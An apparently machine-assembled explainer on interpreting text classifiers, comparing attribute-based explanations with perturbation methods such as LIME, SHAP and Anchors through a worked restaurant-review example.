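# Explaining text classifiers: human-readable attributes compared with input perturbation

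## What a text classifier computes and what an explanation of it must do

A text classifier is a model that assigns text a label, or a probability for each of several labels. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, route complaints and flag toxic comments. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) studies a classifier that takes the facts of a court case and returns, for each of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, the probability that the case alleges a violation. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which return probabilities without reasons. Anyone who wants to know why a comment was removed, or whether the classifier learned an irrelevant pattern from its training data, needs a separate method to explain the output.

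Two families of method approach this from different ends. One changes the words of the text, records how the output moves, and reports which words mattered. The other connects the classifier's internal numbers with attributes, which are properties of a text that people can name and judge, such as "slow service". (Much of the literature says "concept" where this means attribute, hence the word's appearance in the names of several methods.)

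### From words to a probability

In an invented example, a two-label classifier gives the restaurant review "The soup was cold and nobody came for an hour" a 0.95 probability of being negative.

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to split the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, and others are parts of words. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026) slides present parts of words as a compromise between single characters, which can spell anything, and whole words, which are more efficient. One common procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. "Soup" probably stays one token, but a rarer word may be split into several, so the network's input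 units don't always match the words a person reads.

BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which still underlies many classifiers, also limits the length of its input. It takes at most 512 tokens, of which 510 are the user's text and two are special markers (*Beyond Token Limits*, 2025). Roughly 80 per cent of the training documents that El Kacemi and colleagues used were longer than that, so they kept only the first 256 tokens and the last 256. The text in the middle of those documents had no influence on the output, even if it was legally important.

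Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The network recomputes these vectors layer by layer, and at each layer the vector for one token draws on the vectors for all the others, to its left and to its right. After a dozen layers, the vector for "cold" carries information about soup. One of the two special markers sits at the front of the text and has no meaning of its own. *Fine-Tuning BERT for Sequence-Level and Token-Level Applications*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this marker's final vector to encode the whole input and feeds it to the small network that produces the label probabilities. We call this vector the hidden representation, $h$. In the base-size BERT it has 768 numbers.

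The last step is short. A matrix of weights $W$ and a vector of constants $b$ turn $h$ into one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A probability of 0.95 for "negative" means that its score exceeds the score for "positive" by about 2.94, because $e^{2.94}$ is about 19 and $19/(19+1) = 0.95$.

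Large language models can also classify text when prompted for a label. But *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that BERT-type networks trained further on labelled examples matched or beat prompting, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. So people still use these smaller classifiers and need explanations of them.

The owner of the classifier can inspect every number that led to 0.95, but almost none of them help explain the prediction. The score for "negative" is the sum of a constant and 768 products, each a number in $h$ times a weight. The owner can sort these products by size, but nobody knows what the 212th number in $h$ stands for, so learning that it contributed most doesn't explain the prediction.

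A single number in $h$ need not stand for anything. If we rotate $h$ with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and undo the rotation in the weights, the numbers in the vector change but every probability stays the same, because $(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh$. So, as far as this last step is concerned, the training objective does not favour a version of $h$ in which one number tracks slow service. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that standard training does not require representations to break down into meaningful units. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds models with readable parts and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the algebra above does not depend on the paper's argument. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), describes a related obstacle,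 in which a single unit of a network encodes several unrelated features at once.

The weights are no easier to understand, and base-size BERT has about 110 million of them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, mention printing all the weights as arguably the least abstract explanation possible. Such a printout omits nothing about the computation, but according to the social science account that the paper draws on, an effective explanation selects one or two causes from a possibly endless number.

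### Two explanations of one review

A word explanation uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The method runs the classifier on perturbations, which are changed copies of the input, such as the review without "cold" or without "nobody" and "hour". A word matters if removing it changes the output. Here, removing "cold" lowers the probability of "negative", while removing "the" barely changes it. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, fits a simple linear model to the results. For the soup review, the explanation is the sentence with "cold", "nobody" and "hour" highlighted. The reader still has to combine these words to identify the complaint, since "hour" is not negative by itself and "nobody" can be part of praise, as in "nobody left hungry".

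An attribute explanation starts from the hidden representation $h$. A function called an attribute mapping turns $h$ into scores for a list of attributes, and the explanation accounts for the label through those scores. For the same review, the explanation might be "poor food, slow service". Neither "slow" nor "service" appears in the review, and the complaint about waiting comes from the whole phrase "nobody came for an hour" rather than from any single word. An attribute can name that complaint, but only if someone has included it in the list. If the classifier responds to something missing from the list, the explanation can't mention it. "Poor food" also omits the detail that the soup was cold rather than, say, too salty.

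Madsen, Reddy and Chandar describe a trade-off in which more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely. This is only a tendency, since a highlighted word can misrepresent the classifier as badly as an attribute can.

### What each kind of explanation needs

Someone who can only send in texts and receive outputs can already produce a word explanation, though it helps a great deal if the outputs include probabilities. *ICX360* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for explaining language models, separates methods that need only the output text from methods that also need the model's probabilities. In the soup review, the label may well stay "negative" whichever single word is removed, so three separate deletions would all give the same result. The probability can still change, for example from 0.95 to 0.85, which shows that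 the deleted word affected the output.

An attribute mapping needs the classifier's hidden representations of the review in question and of the other texts used to fit the mapping. It usually also needs people's judgements of which of those texts complain about slow service. Fitting the mapping doesn't change the classifier. Commercial models often can't be explained this way, because their owners sell the outputs and keep the internals private. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) reports the same limitation for a classifying layer added on top of language models. The method worked only with open-weight models, whose hidden representations are accessible.

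Retraining is the most demanding option. Engineers can, for instance, train a concept bottleneck model, which scores a text on a set of attributes and predicts the label from those scores. This requires control of the weights, suitable training data and enough computing power. It also produces a different classifier, whose future decisions may be easier to follow but which can't show why the original classifier led a platform to remove a particular comment.

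Auditors describe similar distinctions as black-, grey- and white-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access covers inputs and outputs, grey-box access gives a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the activations (the internal numbers computed for each input) and the ability to train the model further. Definitions of grey-box access vary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include hidden activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but no access to its internals. An attribute mapping is possible under the first definition but not the second, so knowing that access is "grey-box" is not enough to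 determine whether a given method will run.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

The literature has standard names for the distinction between explaining a finished classifier and retraining one. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, call an explanation post-hoc if someone computes it after the model has been developed without regard to explanation, and intrinsic if it is part of the model's architecture. Explanations by perturbation are post-hoc. Attribute explanations can be either kind, and a test to tell the two apart is useful because they can look identical.

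Gao and colleagues require the output to be computed from the readable part, so that changing that part directly changes the output. Suppose a display next to the soup review shows "slow service: 0.9", and someone changes the 0.9 to zero. If a post-hoc mapping produced the score, the classifier still returns 0.95, because the output never depended on the score. A concept bottleneck model computes the label from the scores, so the probability can change.

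Post-hoc methods leave the classifier's performance unchanged, work on off-the-shelf models, and can be used in legal proceedings, where the disputed decision has already been made. Their drawback is that they only approximate the classifier's computation, and the approximation may be poor. Building the explanation into the model usually removes only part of this problem because, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, the architecture often constrains just one portion of an "interpretable" model and the rest stays opaque. In the soup example, the model might simply add the attribute scores to get 0.95, but still compute "slow service: 0.9" from the sentence through the same unreadable layers as before. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking.

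### Four things a good explanation might be

Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating two properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

Suppose the invented classifier has learned, from training data full of complaints about waiting, that "hour" is a near-certain sign of a bad review, and that the rest of the soup sentence hardly affects its output. The explanation "Poor food, slow service" would then be wrong about the classifier, though it would satisfy almost any reader. The classifier would also label "The soup was superb and we happily stayed for an hour" negative. Highlighting only "hour" would be faithful and would tell a developer what they want to know, though most people would take it for a bug in the explanation method.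 Jacovi and Goldberg give a case with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge will take it for the real reason.

Fidelity is narrower. It applies to explanations that are themselves models and produce outputs of their own, such as the linear model that LIME fits, and it measures how closely those outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of texts. One can count how often the labels agree. For numerical outputs there is also $R^2$, which Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, computes between a network $f$ and a linear surrogate $g$ (a simpler stand-in that imitates the network):

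$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing their average. Fidelity can depend heavily on the measure chosen. Suppose the classifier gives four other reviews probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.15 of being negative, and a surrogate gives them 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40. With a cut-off of one half, the two assign the same label to every review, so fidelity measured by label agreement is perfect, but $R^2$ is about 0.44. Neither measure uses the true labels. Eshbaugh stresses that fidelity is agreement with the model, not with the task, so copying the classifier's mistakes raises a surrogate's fidelity.

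High fidelity still does not guarantee faithfulness. A surrogate for the classifier that reacts to "hour" might instead use a score for slow service. The two would mostly agree on ordinary restaurant reviews, because people who complain about slow service tend to say how long they waited. They would disagree on reviews of long, happy lunches, but a test set without such reviews would not reveal this. Treating matching outputs as evidence of matching reasoning assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind much existing work and leave its merits for later discussion.

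Intelligibility, finally, is how well people understand an explanation and can use it. An explanation can be faithful but unintelligible, like the printout of 110 million weights, or intelligible but implausible to most readers, like "because it contains the word 'hour'". The way an explanation is displayed can also make it harder to understand. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) examines how LIME and a similar method, SHAP, display their results in languages written from right to left.

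Asking people which explanation they prefer does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether an explanation agrees with the words a human annotator marks as the reason for a label does not test faithfulness either. An annotator would surely mark "cold" and "nobody came for an hour", whatever the classifier responded to.

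Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its decisions.

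Attribute explanations can also go wrong by giving a number the wrong name. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns the number's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which includes whether the name describes what the number encodes. For example, a score named "slow service" might affect the output as the explanation says but also rise whenever a reviewer complains about the bill, so its name would be inaccurate.

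Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses something, and a long enough search will find a text on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of inputs, which can be as small as one text and its near neighbours. An explanation of the soup review's classification might hold for that sentence and small variations on it, but be useless for a hotel review.

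## Fitting a local model to perturbed copies of a text

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time by approximating the classifier's behavior on texts close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for use with any classifier, whatever its internal design. They assumed that a classifier too complicated to summarize as a whole may still respond in a simple way to small changes in one text. LIME fits a linear model, called the local surrogate, to those responses, and the model's weights are the explanation.

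### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME begins by listing the distinct words of the text. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, then marks each word to keep with a one and each word to delete with a zero. The soup review ("The soup was cold and nobody came for an hour") has ten distinct words, so ten ones stand for the full review, and changing the fourth to a zero stands for the review without "cold". The surrogate takes only the mask as input, while the classifier still receives text.

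The next step is to draw masks at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. The software picks how many words to delete, with every number from one up to the whole text equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. If a chosen word occurs several times, every occurrence is deleted. A perturbed copy of the soup review loses 5.5 of its ten words on average, so many copies are fragments such as "soup cold came an". No reviewer would write such fragments, and the classifier may classify them oddly.

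The LIME software draws 5,000 masks by default. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 when they timed the method and 15,000 in their experiments. A text with ten distinct words has only 1,024 possible masks, so 5,000 draws cover most of them. A text with fifty distinct words has about $10^{15}$, and 5,000 draws cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Each copy goes through the classifier, which returns a probability for the label under explanation. (With more than two labels, LIME explains each label separately.) Copies that keep more of the original text count for more in the fit. A function called the proximity kernel sets their weight:

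$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad D(z) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Here $D$ is the cosine distance between the mask $z$ and the mask of all ones, $d$ is the number of distinct words, $k$ is how many of them the mask keeps, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as $D$ grows. The default settings that Mardaoui and Garreau report give $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. A copy of the soup review that lacks one word then has a weight of 0.98, one that lacks five has 0.50, and one that lacks nine has 0.02. The fit is only loosely local, since a copy with half its words missing still counts half as much as the original.

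The last step is the fit itself. LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $x_z$ is the text that mask $z$ leaves and $f(x_z)$ is the classifier's probability for it. The sum penalizes the surrogate for missing the classifier's outputs, especially on copies close to the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and to infinity otherwise. Trying every possible set of $K$ words would take too long, so they first select $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and then fit the weights of those words by weighted least squares. In their experiments $K$ was 10. The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive weight if it counts towards the label and a negative one if it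 counts against it.

Such a list can expose a bad classifier even when its measured accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back from training. For one post, LIME's explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were labelled "Atheism".

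### The soup review in eight versions

If only "cold", "nobody" and "hour" can be removed and the other seven words always stay, the review has eight versions, few enough to do the fit by hand. The classifier's scores below are invented, and the last column gives the outputs of a linear surrogate fitted with equal weight on all eight versions.

| Mask (cold, nobody, hour) | Classifier's probability of "negative" | Linear surrogate |
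|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 011 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 110 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 010 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 001 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 000 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

With equal counts, the least-squares weight of a word is the average score of the four versions that contain it minus the average of the four that don't. For "cold" this is $0.6625 - 0.3875 = 0.275$. The weights of "nobody" and "hour" are both 0.25. The surrogate adds these weights to a constant of 0.1375, and its $R^2$ is about 0.89.

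The apparently good fit hides the classifier's response to the combination of "nobody" and "hour". In the table, when "cold" is absent, adding either word alone raises the score by 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.30, but adding both raises it by 0.55. A linear surrogate has to give each word the same effect in every version. It assigns 0.25 to each of these words, which is close for the pair (0.50 against 0.55) but much too high for either word alone.

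Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user. In this case the user would see a fit of 0.89 and probably feel reassured.

Counting all versions equally also leaves out the proximity kernel. On the three-word masks, LIME's default kernel gives the full review a weight of 1, versions missing one word 0.76, versions missing two 0.24, and the version missing all three almost nothing. The fit then gives "cold" 0.25 and the other two words 0.31 each, so "cold" drops from the most important word to the least. This happens because, close to the full review, deleting "cold" lowers the score by only 0.20, whereas deleting "nobody" or "hour" lowers it by 0.35. Both rankings are valid, but they average over different sets of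 texts, and users can't tell from the weights alone which set was used.

Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the kernel's width. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative weight under a narrow kernel and a positive weight under the default one.

### LIME on classifiers that people already understand

If someone knows exactly how a classifier works, they can check whether LIME recovers it. Mardaoui and Garreau did this mathematically for classifiers that use TF-IDF, an older way of turning a text into a vector with one number per word. The number is larger if the word is frequent in the text and smaller if it is common in the whole collection, and the vector is scaled to length one. They proved that LIME's weights approach fixed values as the number of perturbed copies grows, and found a formula for those values. They also proved that the limiting weights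 for the sum of two classifiers are the sums of the limiting weights for each.

If a classifier returns 1 when a particular word is present and 0 when it isn't, LIME correctly gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. If the rule requires several words at once, each of them gets a clearly positive weight. With a wide kernel, the weights of the other words shrink towards zero as the text gets longer.

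The same results show that the problem in the soup table is general. For a rule that requires two words, the paper's approximations for wide kernels and long texts give each word a weight of about 0.5. A rule that requires either word also gives each a weight of about 0.5, by additivity, because it equals the sum of the two single-word rules minus the rule that requires both. A classifier that adds 0.5 for each word gets the same weights. So a user who sees "nobody 0.5, hour 0.5" can't tell whether the classifier requires both words, requires only one, or adds a separate score for each.

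For a linear classifier, LIME's weight for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the classifier's coefficient for that word and the word's TF-IDF value in the text. The factor exceeds one because the TF-IDF vector is scaled to length one, so deleting some words increases the values of those that remain. The factor is nearly the same for every word, so the words keep their ranking.

The convergence theorem is weak because the number of copies it requires includes a factor of $e^{160}$, or more than $10^{69}$, at the default kernel width. However, LIME's weights matched the predicted ones well in experiments with 5,000 copies, so the huge number probably comes from the method of proof. A more serious limit is that TF-IDF ignores word order, so the results for rules and linear classifiers don't carry over directly to a network like BERT.

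Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier run three tests with simulated users on two sets of 2,000 reviews, one of books and one of DVDs. In each set, 1,600 reviews were for training. The results are of historical interest because all the classifiers predate BERT and most used only the presence or absence of words in a review.

The first test used logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any review, so the important words were known. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of them on average, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which keeps deleting the most influential remaining word until the label changes or ten words are gone, did substantially worse on decision trees. Deleting one word often leaves a decision tree's prediction unchanged, which gives the greedy method no signal, whereas LIME deletes many words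 at once.

The second test measured whether explanations help a user decide which predictions to trust. The researchers marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting all the marked words changed it. A simulated user subtracted the weights of any marked words in LIME's explanation and distrusted the prediction if this changed the surrogate's label. The score was F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that were trusted. Over 100 runs with four kinds of classifier, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100. The next-best method, which approximates the classifier globally and ranks words by the slope of the approximation, scored between 81.7 and 94.3. The greedy method scored between 45.0 and 58.1, and randomly chosen words between 14.2 and 14.8.

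The experiment's design partly explains the gap between LIME and the two weakest methods. Greedy and random explanations have no weights to subtract, so their simulated users distrusted a prediction if even one marked word appeared in its explanation. A quarter of the vocabulary was marked, so ten randomly chosen words would include no marked word only about 6 per cent of the time ($0.75^{10}$), and users of random explanations distrusted nearly every prediction. The comparison with the runner-up is fairer, and LIME led it by about 2 to 13 points. The test also determined the right answer by deleting words, which suits LIME because it learns from deletions.

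In the third test, a simulated user chose between two random forests that were equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data. The gap arose because some artificial features predicted the label only in the training and validation data. The user marked those features as untrustworthy when they appeared in explanations and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME's explanations led to the better forest more often than the greedy method's did. The simulated user applied a fixed rule and couldn't misread an explanation as a person might, but Ribeiro and colleagues later ran experiments with real people.

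### Shapley values

LIME's designers chose its kernel and complexity limit because they seemed sensible. A rival approach derives the weights from properties that an explanation should have. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the classifier's score.

Imagine adding the words to the text one at a time and recording how much each one changes the score when it arrives. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* writes it this way, here with $v(S)$ for the score of the text that keeps only the words in $S$:

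$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{r}\Big[v(B_i^r \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^r)\Big]$$

$M$ is the number of words, $r$ runs over all orders, and $B_i^r$ is the set of words that arrive before word $i$.

The three words can be added in six orders, and each word's value is the average of what it adds across them. "Cold" adds 0.30 when it comes first or second (four orders) and 0.20 when it comes last (two orders), so its value is $1.6/6 \approx 0.267$. "Nobody" adds 0.10 when it comes first (two orders) or second after "cold" (one order), 0.45 when it comes second after "hour" (one order), and 0.35 when it comes last (two orders), so its value is $1.45/6 \approx 0.242$. "Hour" has the same value. The three values add up to 0.75, the difference between the scores of the full review (0.95) and the version with all three words removed (0.20).

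*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls this last property local accuracy. The equal-count surrogate above lacks it, since it gives the full review 0.9125. The paper adds two more conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a word absent from the original text gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's value doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that add up one number per word, only Shapley values meet all three conditions, and that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values.

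Computing Shapley values exactly requires the score of every possible mask, and the number of masks doubles with each additional word. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead estimates them with the same kind of weighted linear fit that LIME uses. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the kernel with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

where $k$ is again the number of words kept. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP in a similar way, as a linear fit with squared error to masks drawn according to this kernel. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and to the text with every word removed, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly at both ends. With three words, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. A least-squares fit to those six scores, forced through 0.20 and 0.95, gives 0.267, 0.242 and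 0.242 again.

With all ten words of the review, KernelSHAP's kernel gives a weight of 0.1 both to a mask that deletes one word and to a mask that keeps only one. A mask that keeps five words gets a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives very little weight to texts that have lost almost all their words, whereas KernelSHAP weights them as heavily as texts that have lost almost none.

Lundberg and Lee define the score for a missing word as an average over what could have stood in its place. SHAP's text software instead replaces the word with a fixed mask token and runs the classifier once.

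Shapley values don't solve the interaction problem either. The value for "nobody" is 0.242, but the word adds 0.10 when "hour" is absent and at least 0.35 when "hour" is present.

### Giving credit to groups of words

Partition SHAP arranges the words in a tree and divides the credit from the top down. SHAP's *Exact explainer* documentation describes the results as Owen values, which come from applying the Shapley calculation repeatedly to nested groups. According to SHAP's reference page, if the tree is balanced, the number of classifier calls needed for an exact calculation grows with the square of the number of features, whereas for KernelSHAP it grows exponentially. An older guide, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, calls the method the default for text, where it makes sense to give credit to a continuous stretch of the input.

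Suppose the tree puts "nobody" and "hour" in one group and "cold" on its own. The group adds 0.55 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes after "cold", so it gets the average, 0.50. "Cold" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after the group, so it gets 0.25. A display can highlight the pair as a unit, which describes this classifier better than any list of single words. If the method then splits the group's credit, each of the two words gets 0.25.

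The drawback is that someone has to choose the tree. A tree based on position might first join "cold" to "nobody", which are only one word apart. Then "cold" gets 0.275, "nobody" 0.25 and "hour" 0.225. "Nobody" and "hour" now have different values, although swapping them in the table of scores would change nothing.

All the rows below come from the same eight scores.

| Calculation | cold | nobody | hour |
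|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only this word from the full review | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Linear fit, all versions equal | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear fit, LIME's default kernel | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Partition SHAP, "nobody" grouped with "hour" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partition SHAP, "cold" grouped with "nobody" | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

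### Anchors: rules instead of weights

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's weights with an anchor, a set of words that is enough, with high probability, to keep the classifier's label the same however the rest of the text changes. The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, illustrates the motive with the word "not". LIME gives "not" a positive weight in some sentences and a negative one in others, so a user who has read one explanation may wrongly apply it to the next sentence. An anchor can pair "not" with "bad", or with "good".

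An anchor's precision is the probability that a perturbed copy that keeps the anchor's words gets the same label as the original. Its coverage is the share of texts in a collection that contain all the anchor's words. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives an example from a positive restaurant review, in which "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" form an anchor with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 12 per cent.

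The method looks for the anchor with the widest coverage among those that meet a precision threshold, 0.95 by default. Coverage takes a lot of computation to measure, so the standard software looks for the shortest such anchor instead, since shorter anchors tend to apply to more texts. To estimate precision, it randomly replaces words outside the anchor with a meaningless token, each with probability one half. Even a short text has too many possible anchors to test them all, so the software uses an approximate search.

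In the soup table, suppose the label is "negative" when the score is above 0.5. If we always keep "cold" and either keep or remove each of the other two words, the four possible scores are 0.95, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. Three of these are negative, so the precision of "cold" is 0.75. "Nobody" and "hour" also have a precision of 0.75. Every pair of words has a precision of 1, so the three pairs tie as anchors. Again, the result doesn't show the special relation between "nobody" and "hour", because an anchor depends only on whether each score is above the cut-off. If a score of exactly 0.50 counted as negative, "cold" would be an anchor by itself.

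Lopardo and colleagues analysed how a version of Anchors that tests every candidate behaves on classifiers based on TF-IDF. They proved that the chosen anchor never includes words the classifier ignores, and that for linear classifiers it consists of the words with the largest positive coefficients, adjusted for how rare each word is. They also found a flaw that arises because the method replaces each occurrence of a repeated word separately. If a rule requires both "cold" and "hour", and a text contains "cold" five times and "hour" once, at least one "cold" remains in 97 per cent of the perturbed copies. "Hour" alone therefore passes the 0.95 threshold, and the explanation omits "cold" even though the rule requires it. LIME avoids this problem by deleting all occurrences of a word together.

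### Word, phrase or sentence

All these methods need a list of units to delete, but the units don't have to be words. AWS's *ClarifyTextConfig* page describes a commercial explanation tool that lets the user choose between tokens, sentences and paragraphs.

Single words work poorly as units of explanation in long texts. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, criticize existing methods for either picking out scattered tokens or spreading small weights over many. They have a reason to stress this weakness, since they propose an alternative, a network trained to produce masks that hide whatever is irrelevant to the label. But their criticism is plausible, because several words in a 200-word review usually express the same complaint, and deleting any one of them hardly changes the score.

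Sentences are easier to read in isolation than words, and a text has far fewer of them. A review with twelve sentences has 4,096 masks, few enough to run the classifier on all of them. But a sentence often contains more than one reason for the classifier's label. The soup review is a single sentence, so a sentence-level explanation could only be that the whole review made the classifier call it negative.

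Phrases lie in between. If "nobody" and "hour" are always kept or removed together, four versions of the review remain, with scores of 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20. A linear fit gives "cold" 0.25 and the phrase 0.50, and $R^2$ rises from 0.89 to 0.99. The fit improves because the four versions with only one of the two words are gone, so the surrogate no longer splits the pair's effect between "nobody" and "hour". Dropping those versions also removes the only evidence that the classifier needs both words.

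## How the perturbed texts are made, and when they mislead

A word explanation depends on the classifier's outputs for perturbed texts, and deleting words often produces texts unlike anything in the classifier's training data, called out-of-distribution texts. Deleting "nobody" and "hour" from the soup review leaves "The soup was cold and came for an". The classifier returns a probability for this fragment, as it would for any string of words, and the surrogate uses that probability as evidence about the review.

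A classifier that does well on held-out reviews will probably do well on other reviews of the same kind. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck point out in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) that this assurance doesn't extend to perturbed inputs, because they come from a different distribution. Some perturbed inputs are also so improbable that users may not care how the classifier labels them.

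One odd score for a perturbed text can change how an explanation ranks the words. Suppose that, in the invented scores for the soup review, the classifier gave "The soup was cold and came for an" 0.30 instead of 0.50, and the other seven scores stayed the same. The Shapley value of "cold" would fall from 0.267 to 0.200, and the values of "nobody" and "hour" would rise from 0.242 to 0.275. "Cold" would drop from first place to last, although the classifier's score for the real review would not change.

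Because perturbed texts differ from real ones, someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves differently on perturbed inputs, which can make a perturbation-based explainer report false reasons for the model's decisions.

A classifier that judges grammar is the extreme case. Suppose it correctly labels "The waiters was very rude" as unacceptable. A good explanation would point to "was", and perhaps "waiters". But deleting "was" leaves "The waiters very rude", deleting "waiters" leaves "The was very rude", and no other set of deletions produces a grammatical sentence. An accurate classifier would call nearly every copy unacceptable, so its score would barely change and the surrogate would have almost nothing to fit. Replacing "was" with "were" repairs the sentence. Deletion is less of a problem for sentiment classifiers, because even "soup cold" sounds like a complaint.

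### Filling the gap

The simplest replacement is a placeholder. SHAP's text software uses BERT's mask token, while *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) simulates removing a word by replacing it with the unknown-vocabulary token. The other words and their positions stay fixed, and the classifier can detect that something is missing. BERT has seen mask tokens before, because it learned to predict masked words in its first stage of training. But the labelled reviews later used to train it as a classifier normally contain no such tokens, and real reviews don't have placeholders for half their words.

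A language model can fill the gap with a likely word instead. The kept words again stay fixed, and the result usually reads naturally, but the new word has a meaning of its own. If "hot" replaces "cold", the change in the score measures the difference between those two words rather than the effect of losing "cold". One answer is to average over many fillers. Wang and colleagues define an expected prediction of this kind for classifiers in general:

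$$EP_f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \Pr(m \mid z)}\big[f(z, m)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the part of the input that stays, and $m$ is the text that fills the rest, sampled according to its probability given $z$. If "cold" is removed from "the soup was cold" but "nobody came for an hour" stays in the sentence, the likely fillers may well be complaints too. The average score over those fillers then hardly differs from the original, and "cold" is rated as unimportant even if the classifier's score depends heavily on it.

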